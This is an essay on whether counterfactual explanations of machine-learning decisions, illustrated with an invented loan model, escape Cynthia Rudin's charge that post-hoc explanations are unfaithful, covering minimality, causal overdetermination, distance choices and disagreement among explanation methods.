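# Whether counterfactual explanations escape the charge of post-hoc unfaithfulness

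## The charge against post-hoc explanations and the case for counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of a case for which a machine-learning model would have given a different, specified output. In the usual example, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €45,000. Critics of trying to explain opaque models, above all the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue that any explanation added to a model afterwards must partly misstate what the model does. A counterfactual looks like an exception, because somebody with access to the model can enter the higher income and see whether the output changes.

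Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks are, or if a company keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to such a model after training. Many of these procedures build a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box either across all inputs or only near one of them. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates artificial cases around an input, labels them with the black box's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction into contributions from individual features.

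Fidelity is how closely an explanation agrees with the model's outputs, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the way the model reaches them. Definitions of faithfulness vary, and much of the disagreement below arises because people switch from one term to the other.

An invented lender makes these terms concrete. Its model sees an applicant's income and savings, both in thousands of euros, and a postcode group, which is either 0 or 1. It approves the loan if at least one of these conditions holds:

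- income is at least 45;
- income is at least 30 and savings are at least 20;
- income is at least 30 and the postcode group is 1;
- income is between 36 and 37 and savings are at most 6.

The last condition makes no financial sense. It represents a quirk that a model can pick up from stray patterns in its training data. An applicant with an income of 30, savings of 5 and postcode group 0 meets none of the conditions, so the model refuses her. The lender does not disclose the rules, so the model is a black box to her, but anyone with the list above can check an explanation against it. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where the decision changes. If only her income rises, she crosses it at 36, 37 and 45.

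### Rudin's argument

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour, which she takes to be the most common current use of the word. Her central argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that imitates it.
2. If the imitation were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original.
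3. In that case nobody would need the original, only the explanation, and the original would have been interpretable (simple enough in form for people to follow) all along.
4. But the original is a black box. So the explanation is not completely faithful, and it may misrepresent the original in some part of the feature space.

She writes that "Explanations must be wrong". Her argument is short and, for surrogates of complicated models, hard to fault, but it depends heavily on its first step. The sentence "the lender refuses everyone with an income under 30" is true of the invented model without exception, yet it does not equal the model, because it leaves out everybody else. The dilemma applies to explanations that assign an output to every input, or to every input in some region, in a simpler form than the black box has. A statement that covers less can be true even though the model remains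 a black box.

The third step is also weaker for secret models than for complicated ones. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, in parole and bail decisions. On Rudin's own reading of its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. A complete and correct explanation could therefore exist, but the company has a commercial reason not to give it.

Rudin brings several complaints under this argument, and they need separate treatment, because an explanation can be innocent of one and guilty of another.

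The most direct problem is approximation error. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and somebody who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that such a person can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it. For example, summarising the invented lender as "approves if income is at least 45" gives the wrong answer for every applicant who qualified through savings, postcode or the quirk. According to *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019), LIME does not measure the fidelity of its own regression or ensure that the regression classifies the applicant's own case correctly. The case for importance scores has not improved much since Rudin wrote. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points to wide disagreement between scores whose inventors all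 claim faithfulness, and to theoretical work suggesting that faithful scores of this kind may be impossible.

A surrogate can also get the outputs right through the wrong features. Rudin's example is the prediction of rearrest after release from prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that a person will be arrested because he is black. The rule would misdescribe how the model computes its predictions, even while reproducing them. She thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin says that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that it is "entirely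 possible" that race plays no part beyond those correlations. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) still called the dependence unclear. Whether or not COMPAS depends on race, two models can agree on every person in a dataset while using different information, so even perfect fidelity on the data would not establish faithfulness. Rudin's own example thus shows a difference between "perfect fidelity" and complete faithfulness, which she treats as the same thing in her dilemma.

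The remaining complaint is that an explanation can omit too much even when nothing in it is false. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Each may accurately show which parts of the image influenced the network, but neither shows how the network used them. Rudin and colleagues compare this to an estate agent who says that the roof and the backyard determined the price of a house but doesn't explain how.

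That later paper repeats that approximations must be imperfect, "otherwise one would throw out the black box", but concludes that post-hoc explanations are "wrong (or misleading) too often". It also extends the charge from surrogates to derivatives, measures of variable importance and "other statistics". The revised charge is easier to defend, because one good counterexample would refute the logical claim that explanations "must be wrong" but not the claim that they mislead readers too often. It is also harder to escape, because even a true explanation can mislead the people who read it.

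Rudin also argues that black boxes are mostly unnecessary, however good their explanations are. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and number of past offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. If she is right that simple models predict as well as black boxes for most high-stakes decisions, people should use the simple models, even if the black boxes could be explained perfectly. Defending counterfactuals against the charge of unfaithfulness does not answer this argument.

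### Two ways of answering

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) answer Rudin by conceding that post-hoc explanations are not faithful but arguing that they can still be valuable. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and we rely on them anyway. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change when its input changed, and they count that ability as a degree of causal understanding. They also cite a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Teams given saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the system alone, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the maps from that of the radiologists. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*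 (2024) similarly defends local explanations as distinct tools for learning something about a model, and argues for refining and validating them rather than abandoning them as Rudin proposes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) still describes the usefulness of these methods as the subject of an ongoing debate.

Defenders of counterfactuals answer more boldly. They say that the charge does not apply to them in the first place.

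Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, for reasons as much legal as technical. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, had prompted talk of a "right to explanation". They saw four obstacles. The regulation contains no legally binding right to explanation. A binding right would cover only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Complex systems are hard to explain, especially to lay people. Companies also want to protect their trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system. Wachter and colleagues proposed to avoid all four obstacles by giving people a small amount of information that they could understand without knowing how the model works. For example, an applicant with an income of £30,000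 might be told that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change before applying again.

The proposal rests on a distinction between conveying an algorithm's internal logic and describing how its decision depends on external facts. Earlier work on explanation had mostly tried to convey the internal logic. Wachter and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for a lay audience, and they note that even the toy network they train to predict law students' grades has 941 weights. A counterfactual describes how the output differs between two sets of facts, without describing the internal logic.

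"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" draws on the theory of knowledge to argue that counterfactuals count as explanations. If a person would stop believing something were some fact otherwise, then that fact helps to explain the belief, whether or not it is good evidence. For example, somebody may trust a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn, even though the star sign has no bearing on whether the colleague deserves trust. In the same way, an applicant's income can explain a refusal even if the lender hasn't shown that income predicts repayment. Under the paper's formal definition, the model returned one score "because" certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another had the values been different. That "because" is a stronger claim than the statement that different values would have changed the score. An ideal counterfactual is also supposed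 to be the closest one, which adds the claim that no nearer input would have produced the other score.

They argue against surrogates with a one-variable example. They take a curved score function and fit a straight line to it around the same point several times, varying only the width of the range fitted. Depending on the width, the line slopes up or down, so the "explanation" implies either that raising the variable helps or that it hurts. They then use the lines to look for a value that brings the score down to −10. One line gives a value at which the true score is 91.5, and another gives a value at a local peak. A counterfactual search on the function itself returns 2.15, which works. The example is built to make the point, and they grant that the two approaches are "generally incomparable", since somebody who wanted the local slope would get no help from the counterfactual. But it does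 show that the straight line can give the wrong answer to the applicant's question, and that a checked counterfactual cannot be wrong in that way.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter drew a general conclusion a year later in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018). They describe surrogates as at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". Counterfactual data points, they say, "can be computed exactly", so the quality of an approximation is largely no longer a concern. The pressing concern becomes relevance, because a single data point may contain nothing its recipient wanted to know.

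Later papers state the advantage increasingly strongly. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, write that explanations from proxy models "lie", while counterfactuals are "always truthful" about the underlying model because they give its direct outputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, repeats the claim almost word for word. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) grants that every valid counterfactual, meaning one for which the model gives the target output, has "full local fidelity by construction". *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023), another survey, calls counterfactuals "always faithful to the model's true behavior".

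Full local fidelity here means that the explanation agrees with the model at the one input named, which is correct but nearly trivial once someone has run the model on that input. Faithfulness to the model's behaviour is a different claim and sounds much stronger. Counterfactuals avoid the approximation error Rudin complains about, since there is no surrogate model to disagree with the original. They also partly address her complaint that an explanation can imitate the model using other features. The search varies the model's own inputs, so it cannot attribute a decision to race if the model never receives race. If changing one input alone flips the decision, then the decision does depend on that input, although the counterfactual does not show how the model uses it.

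Constructing an explanation as a counterfactual does not stop it from leaving things out. Wachter and colleagues accept this, calling counterfactuals a "minimal form of explanation" that reveals only some of the dependencies behind a decision and may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system functions. The best defence of counterfactuals is that people rarely want a complete explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of social science research, reports that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that an answer need only cite what differs between the two cases. This is a fair reason to leave some things out, but it does not settle which ones.

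### Rudin on counterfactuals

Rudin's criticism of counterfactuals is milder than her slogan suggests. She discusses them among the arguments people use to defend keeping black boxes, and she objects to the belief that counterfactual explanations are sufficient. She never calls them false, and she hardly could, because she defines an explanation as a separate model that replicates the behaviour of another, and a counterfactual is a changed input with its output. In an appendix she describes a counterfactual as a change sufficient but not necessary for a different prediction, and she allows that such information matters when a person could act to reverse a decision.

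Rudin objects that the lender doesn't know which counterfactual would be most useful to the applicant. Suppose that a refused applicant would have qualified by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, and would also have qualified with a job paying $500 more a week. Both counterfactuals are true, but the useful one is whichever she would find easier to bring about, measured by what Rudin calls "the user's own cost metric". The lender does not have that metric and would struggle to get it. The metric may also change, for instance if the better-paid job proves harder to get than the applicant expected. A computer can find the smallest change under some formula for distance, but whoever wrote the software chose that formula, not the applicant.

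She also objects that a judge or loan officer may need to combine the model's output with information outside the database, and then remarks that counterfactuals have "many of the other pitfalls" in her paper, without saying which. Approximation error cannot be one of them, for the reason already given. Omission surely is, and so is her complaint that a model with 130 hand-typed inputs invites typing errors, since a counterfactual computed from a mistyped form correctly describes how the model treats the mistyped data rather than the person's real data.

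The cost objection applies even to the invented applicant, who has an income of 30 and savings of 5. She could satisfy the lender by earning 15 more or by saving 15 more. These changes are numerically equal, but a nurse on a fixed pay scale who expects a small inheritance would find it easier to increase her savings than her income.

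## What a counterfactual explanation claims and how much of it is guaranteed

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by swapping the roles: the weights stay fixed, and an optimiser adjusts the applicant's data. The search takes the original input $x$, the model $f$, a target output $y'$, and a function $d$ that measures how far a changed input $x'$ lies from $x$. It then tries to solve

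$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The squared term is a loss, which pulls the output towards the target. The distance $d$ penalises changes to the applicant's data, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss counts against the distance. In practice the search goes like this:

1. Choose the target output, for example the score at which the lender approves.
2. Start from random values of $x'$ and adjust them until the sum is as small as the optimiser can make it.
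3. If the output is still too far from the target, raise $\lambda$ and solve again. Stop once it is close enough.
4. Repeat from other random starts, because an optimiser can get stuck at a point that only beats its immediate surroundings, and keep the best result.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value:

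$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

A rise of €5,000 then counts as a small change if incomes vary widely. Minimising the sum of absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

To see what $\lambda$ does, suppose that a lender's score is a tenth of the applicant's income in thousands, that the lender approves scores of 4.5 or more, and that the applicant earns 30. If the distance is the rise in income, the best $x'$ is $45-50/\lambda$ for any $\lambda$ above 10/3. Setting $\lambda=10$ gives an income of 40, $\lambda=100$ gives 44.5 and $\lambda=1000$ gives 44.95. All of these fall short of 45 because, close to the target, stopping slightly short reduces the distance term more than it increases the penalty for missing the target score. Whoever writes the software has to decide how large a shortfall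 to accept, and if the search stops at 44.95, the lender would still refuse the applicant at that income.

### Validity belongs to the check, not the search

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* argues that a valid counterfactual has full fidelity because the search works directly with the black box rather than an approximation of it. But a search can also return an invalid counterfactual. DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its catalogue of evaluation measures that most authors report validity as a percentage of the counterfactuals they generate. This percentage is often, but not always, 100. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), every method reached 100% except Wachter's, which reached 84.6% (± 14.3 points). *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of many methods, found perfect validity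 for most of them but only moderate performance for CADEX on data with both categorical and numerical features.

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) reports two kinds of failure. One method reached its 30-second limit on 9.6% of breast cancer cases and returned nothing. Another, ROAR-LIME, always returned a candidate, but on a wine-quality dataset the model gave the target output for only 72.8% of the candidates. The name suggests that ROAR-LIME searches using LIME's linear surrogates. If so, the search reintroduces the approximation error that Rudin criticizes.

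An empty result is harmless, since nobody receives a false explanation. The lender can easily catch an invalid candidate by running the model on it before writing to the applicant. This check should use the figures that will appear in the letter, after any rounding, and should cover the whole decision procedure. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, stress that a model may only estimate the probability of default, while the lender's system combines that estimate with other considerations and may accept a risky borrower at a high interest rate. Querying the model alone therefore does not test the claim "You would have got the loan", which is about the system's decision.

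### Five claims in one sentence

Take again the invented lender's applicant, with an income of 30, savings of 5 and postcode group 0. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of 36. She could reasonably hear five claims in that sentence:

- the point claim, that the model approves an applicant with an income of 36, savings of 5 and postcode group 0;
- the minimality claim, that no input closer to hers gets approval;
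- the reason claim, that the model refused her because her income was too low;
- the neighbourhood claim, that it also approves higher incomes, and treats similar applicants in the same way;
- the advice claim, that she will get the loan if she raises her income to 36.

Checking the point claim takes one query, and here the claim is true because the model has a quirk that approves incomes between 36 and 37 when savings are at most 6. The neighbourhood claim is false, because the model refuses her again at an income of 40. Establishing a neighbourhood claim would require querying many more inputs or knowing something general about the model, such as that a higher income never lowers the score. In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) trace the problem to the logic of counterfactual sentences, which don't state what they hold fixed. "With €100,000 I would have got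 the loan" and "with €100,000 and a conviction for fraud I would not" can both be true, so the first sentence doesn't imply that everyone earning €100,000 would get the loan.

The advice claim depends on facts outside the model. The lender must still be using the same model when she reapplies, and her other data must still match the counterfactual. Suppose she raises her income to 36 but also saves some of the extra pay, bringing her savings to 7. The quirk no longer applies to her, and the model refuses her. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, add that a predictive model relies on correlations in its training data, which may not reflect causes. Following a recommendation based on the model might therefore change the prediction without making her more likely to repay. Wachter and colleagues were careful to offer advice only on how a person might "possibly"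 receive the desired decision.

### What it takes to show that a counterfactual is the nearest

A simple search might raise the applicant's income in steps of 5 and stop at the first approval. The model refuses her at 35 and 40 and approves her at 45. "You would have got the loan with an income of 45" is then a true point claim, but 45 is not the nearest approval, because the model also approves her at a lower income that the search skipped. Random restarts make such misses less likely but don't rule them out, so finding a good counterfactual doesn't show that no better one exists.

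Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, close this gap with a method called MACE. They translate the model into a logical formula that is true of exactly the input-output pairs the model produces. For a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf becomes one clause. They also write the condition "at most a distance $\delta$ from this applicant" as a formula and give both formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist.

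For the invented applicant, distance is the change in income plus the change in savings, and the postcode group stays fixed. The solver checks whether there is an approved input within a given distance. It finds one within 8, proves there is none within 4, finds one within 6 and proves there is none within 5. Each answer halves the range in which the nearest approval can lie, so ten checks are enough to locate it to within a thousandth of the largest possible distance. MACE returns a counterfactual and a lower bound, with a proof that no approved input lies within that bound. It finds the nearest counterfactual only up to a chosen accuracy, but the bound is exactly what is required for the minimality claim.

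Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with other methods on 500 people whom each model had classified unfavourably. One rival method searches the dataset for the most similar person with the opposite prediction. Its answers are always valid, since the model really gives that person the other output, but they are far from minimal. On the Adult dataset of census records, with a logistic regression model, MACE's counterfactuals required on average 92% less total change. On credit data with a decision tree, the average reduction was 66% at an accuracy of 0.001 and 96% at an accuracy of 0.00001. An accuracy of 0.001 means that the distance to MACE's counterfactual is within 0.001 of the distance to the nearest one. All distances lie between 0 and 1, so when the nearest counterfactual is very close, an error of that size can be many times the true distance.

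The running time of an exact search depends on the solver, and the largest networks in these experiments had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. MACE also needs the model's program to write the formula, although counterfactual explanations were supposed to leave the black box closed. The lender can therefore certify a minimality claim, but an applicant who can only submit inputs and see decisions cannot, unless she can try every closer input. *DASH* (2026) tests fast heuristic searches on cases with a certified optimum, counting how often each finds a valid answer within a given percentage of it. This measures how well a heuristic usually does, but proves nothing about the next applicant's result.

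A claim that a change is minimal also has no definite meaning until a distance measure is chosen. Wachter and colleagues ask what changes would give a law student exactly the average predicted grade. One student has an earlier grade average of 3.1, an entrance score of 39 and a predicted grade slightly above average. Under plain squared distance, the closest answer their search finds is a grade average of 1.5 and a score of 38.4. When they adjust the distance for how widely each variable is spread, the closest answer it finds is 3.0 and 34.

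### The ball around the applicant

An exact nearest counterfactual implies much more than it states. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that if $x'$ is the closest input to $x$ with the opposite label, then every input closer to $x$ than $x'$ must have the same label as $x$. One counterfactual therefore determines the model's label for every input in an open ball around the applicant, with the distance to $x'$ as its radius.

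The invented applicant would need a change of 15 to reach an income of 45 or savings of 20, but only 6 to reach the quirk. The nearest approval is therefore an income of 36 with savings of 5, and no combination of changes to income and savings totalling less than 6 would have helped her. For example, she can infer that she would be refused with an income of 33 and savings of 7, a total change of 5. She can't infer anything about inputs more than 6 away. She can draw the inference only if the lender has told her that 36 is the nearest approval and how it measured distance. If the lender had presented 45 as the nearest, it would have implied refusals everywhere within a distance of 15, which is wrong for applicants in the quirk.

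Dasgupta and colleagues define faithfulness through two quantities. Consistency is the chance that people who receive the same explanation also receive the same prediction. Sufficiency is the chance that people to whom an explanation applies get the prediction it was meant to justify. An exact nearest counterfactual for a yes-or-no model scores 100% on both. Consistency is perfect because everyone whose explanation is the same approved input has been turned down. Sufficiency is perfect because the explanation applies to everyone closer to the person than the counterfactual is, and they all get the same prediction as that person. Counterfactuals can therefore fully satisfy at least one published definition of faithfulness. But that definition covers only a model's outputs, and Rudin's complaint that an explanation may use the wrong features concerned how the model arrives at them.

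### When the decision had two sufficient grounds

The reason claim is harder to defend for a different lender, which refuses anyone who has three or more missed payments or debts above 50% of income, and approves everyone else. A man applies with three missed payments and debts of 60% of his income. If he had missed only two payments, the lender would still have refused him because of his debts. If his debts had been 45%, it would still have refused him because of the missed payments.

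This is overdetermination, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes as an effect with several distinct causes, each sufficient on its own. The paper finds the same problem in attempts to identify the working parts of neural networks, and notes that counterfactual theories of causation struggle with it. If something is a reason only when the decision would have been different without it, then neither the missed payments nor the debts were a reason, and we would have to conclude, wrongly, that the lender refused him for no reason.

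Defenders of counterfactuals have a decent answer. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation as a set of inputs such that changing the whole set changes the decision, while changing only part of it does not. Here the set contains both grounds, and with two missed payments and debts of 50% he would have got the loan. If the man also knows that the set is irreducible, he can work out that either ground alone was enough for a refusal. Without that knowledge he can't, because the point claim alone fits four different lenders: one that looks only at missed payments, one that looks only at debts, one that refuses on either ground, and one that refuses only when both are present. The reason claim therefore depends on a claim about smaller changes, which has to be tested with separate queries.

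Other theories of causation handle the case more directly. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions work by Beckers that treats a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Here, three missed payments are enough for a refusal, so they count as a cause, and the debts count for the same reason. Showing that the missed payments are enough requires checking that the lender refuses people with three missed payments whatever their debts. The counterfactual that changes both features does not test this.

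An explanation can also mislead in the opposite case, where several separate changes would each reverse the decision. Asher and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman earning €50,000 that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000. That may be true, but it may also be true that a man with her salary would have got it. They call this case overdetermined as well, though for the man with missed payments the word meant that no single change would reverse the decision. If the bank says "because your income was too low", it names one factor on which the decision depended but omits her sex, the factor she would most want to know about.

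### Two programs with the same outputs

Suppose two banks apply the missed-payments rule with different programs. Program A checks missed payments first, refuses if there are three or more, and otherwise checks debts. Program B checks debts first. They give the same decision on every possible application. For the man with both problems, however, A refuses without reading his debts, and B refuses without reading his payment record. Philosophers call it preemption when two processes could each have produced an outcome but only one did.

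Programs A and B have the same counterfactuals. A counterfactual for a given target is any input for which the program produces that target, and A and B produce the same output for every input. The distances are also the same, so both programs have the same nearest counterfactual. Collecting more counterfactuals would not distinguish the programs, because even the complete list is the same for both. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which presents a small programming language for describing causal scenarios, notes that equivalent functions need not have the same causes. Its algorithm handles preemption by changing intermediate steps of the process one at a time. Doing this to a bank's model would require access to the model's internal steps.

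Whether this counts as a failure depends on what faithfulness means. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, tie it to the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. If the order of the checks is part of that reasoning, counterfactuals do not represent it, but they don't misrepresent it either unless the bank adds the word "because". The sentence "we refused you because of your debts" would be accurate for program B and false for program A, even though both programs give the same outputs.

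Jacovi and Goldberg also found that researchers who test faithfulness often assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. That assumption would remove the problem. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it interprets two models differently when they make the same decisions, so counterfactuals pass and a method that could tell A from B would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption without defending it, and programs A and B look like a clear counterexample, unless "reasoning process" just means the pattern of outputs.

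Counterfactuals do worse under a second common assumption, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it decides them similarly. A method then fails the test of faithfulness if it explains two such cases differently. Suppose the first invented lender refuses two applicants who both have an income of 30 and are in postcode group 0, one with savings of 9 and the other with savings of 11. The nearest approval for the first is an income of 36 with savings cut to 6. For the second it is savings of 20. Both changes total 9, and both counterfactuals are correct. The explanations differ because of the shape of the lender's decision boundary, which seems to me a better reason to doubt the test than the counterfactuals.

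Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail tests like these somewhere, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. The degree could vary between models or between regions of the input space. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* uses the word differently, to mean consistency with what the model has learned about its data.

The difference between A and B hardly matters to the refused man, since both programs would have given the same decision on any application he could have submitted. It matters more to an engineer who has to repair the program, or a regulator who wants to know which data it uses. Wachter and colleagues promised only to describe how a decision depends on external facts, and by that standard the difference between the two programs doesn't count against their account.

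### What a counterfactual cannot get wrong

An irreducible counterfactual cannot name a feature that has no effect on the output, a guarantee that importance scores lack. If it did, restoring that feature's original value would leave the output unchanged, so a smaller set of changes would have been enough and the counterfactual would not be irreducible. A careless search can still include such a feature, but the lender can catch it by resetting each changed feature in turn and running the model again, which takes three queries for three changed features.

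Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that importance weights can fail to explain a decision. In one of their examples, SHAP attributes a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in a borrower's estimated probability of default to the size of the loan. If a lender refuses everybody above 20% and this borrower is at 30%, removing those points leaves the borrower at about 27.5%, which is still a refusal. The weight may describe the estimate correctly and still point the borrower to something that would not have helped. Weights also don't show how features combine. Someone who learns that income and loan amount mattered most cannot tell whether changing one of them would have been enough, or whether even changing both would have failed.

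Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, leaving race unchanged is no evidence against this. Likewise, the lender has truthfully told the applicant with an income of 30 that she would have got the loan with an income of 36, but she has no way of knowing that she would also have got it on her current income with postcode group 1.

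## Choosing among many true counterfactuals

The lender could truthfully have sent the applicant any of four letters. If nothing else changes, the model approves her with an income of 36, an income of 45, savings of 20 or postcode group 1. It also approves her at every income above 45 and with combinations of changes, such as an income of 50 and savings of 12, so she has infinitely many valid counterfactuals. A letter can mention only a few of them, so the lender needs a rule for choosing.

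One common rule is sparsity, which means changing as few features as possible. It doesn't help here, because each of the four letters changes only one feature. The software still has to return one of them, so a convention such as "take the first one found" breaks the tie. A lender that would rather not mention the postcode can send any of the other three letters and truthfully add that no explanation changes fewer features.

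Distance can also break the tie, but which change is smallest depends on the units. The table below measures the four changes in three ways. The first adds up the raw changes, in thousands of euros. The other two divide the changes in income and savings by each feature's median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, each using a different invented set of customers. This scaling fails for the postcode, because more than half of the customers will normally be in the same postcode group, which makes the median absolute deviation zero. The table therefore follows Mothilal and colleagues in counting any change of category as a distance of 1.

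| Change | Unscaled | Deviations of 10 (income) and 10 (savings) | Deviations of 5 (income) and 20 (savings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to 36 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Income to 45 | 15 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Savings to 20 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Postcode group to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the same model and applicant, the nearest counterfactual is postcode group 1 under the first measure, an income of 36 under the second and savings of 20 under the third.

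Chance can also determine which counterfactual a person receives. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a software library released by Mothilal and colleagues, includes a random search, which Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. The program replaces one feature with another person's value from the training data, then tries two features, then three, and returns the first candidate that changes the decision. The order of attempts depends on the seed, a number that fixes the program's random draws, so the invented applicant might hear about her savings with one seed and her postcode with another.

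### What a distance formula takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, study counterfactuals alongside the "principal reasons", usually no more than four, that US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants. Both kinds of explanation name a few features and leave out the rest. Barocas and colleagues argue that their usefulness depends on four assumptions that people rarely defend.

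The spread of the training data can put different features on a common scale. On one lender's data, $5,000 of income may count as much as one more year in the same job, while on a competitor's data the figure may be $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different explanations. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for her, which was Rudin's complaint. Mothilal and colleagues concede a similar point about categories, that a new degree is hard to get no matter how common degrees are in the data.

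Another assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment, and the lender tells a rejected applicant to earn more. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero and the lender may reject her again. If she stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, and a smaller raise than the lender specified may be enough. If the lender mentions only income, she gets no warning that changing jobs could hurt her application.

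The third assumption is that the loan is the only thing at stake. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay because a lender values long employment. The last assumption is that the model is stable over time, is monotonic (improving a favorable feature never hurts the applicant), and has only two possible outcomes. Real lenders also set interest rates, so they have to choose which outcome the counterfactual should reach. Telling an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan doesn't explain how to qualify for a cheaper one, and the lender could choose the target that earns it the most.

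The comparison with principal reasons shows how much the choice of explanation depends on its purpose. Official guidance on the US rules suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who just passed, or among all applicants. This method picks out her weakest features, whether or not she can change them. A counterfactual search for the easiest changes picks out different ones. Barocas and colleagues warn that such a search could hide a decision's dependence on race and leave people believing that factors under their control determined the outcome.

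They do not think the lender can solve this by learning more about its applicants. To know which change would suit an applicant best, it would need to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade her privacy. They recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one lawyers owe their clients, to choose explanations that serve the applicant's interests.

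### How much ten methods disagree

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much freedom a provider gains just by choosing among published methods. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 decisions by each model with 12 methods, producing 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods were counterfactual, and the other two were SHAP and Anchors, which states a rule under which the prediction stays the same.

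One of their examples comes from the Adult census data, where a model predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicts that a 26-year-old widow who works in local government earns less. One method found no counterfactual for her. Another changed ten of her 14 features, making her a man from Portugal with a doctorate. Two others changed only her capital gains, from 0 to 8,614. A provider who wanted to keep sex out of the explanation could use either of these two.

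To see how often this works, Brughmans and colleagues calculated the share of features missing from at least one of the available explanations. With all ten counterfactual methods, the average was 99.6% for both kinds of model. This figure counts every feature, including those with no influence on the decision, so it doesn't measure how often a provider can hide a sensitive feature that the model relies on. A single method also scores highly if it changes few features. The sparsest of the ten changed 15.7% of the features on average for the random forests, so it left out about 84% on its own.

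On both the Adult dataset, which includes sex and race, and the German credit data, the share was 100.0% for both models. So for practically every decision sampled from these datasets, a provider with all ten methods could have avoided mentioning any feature it chose.

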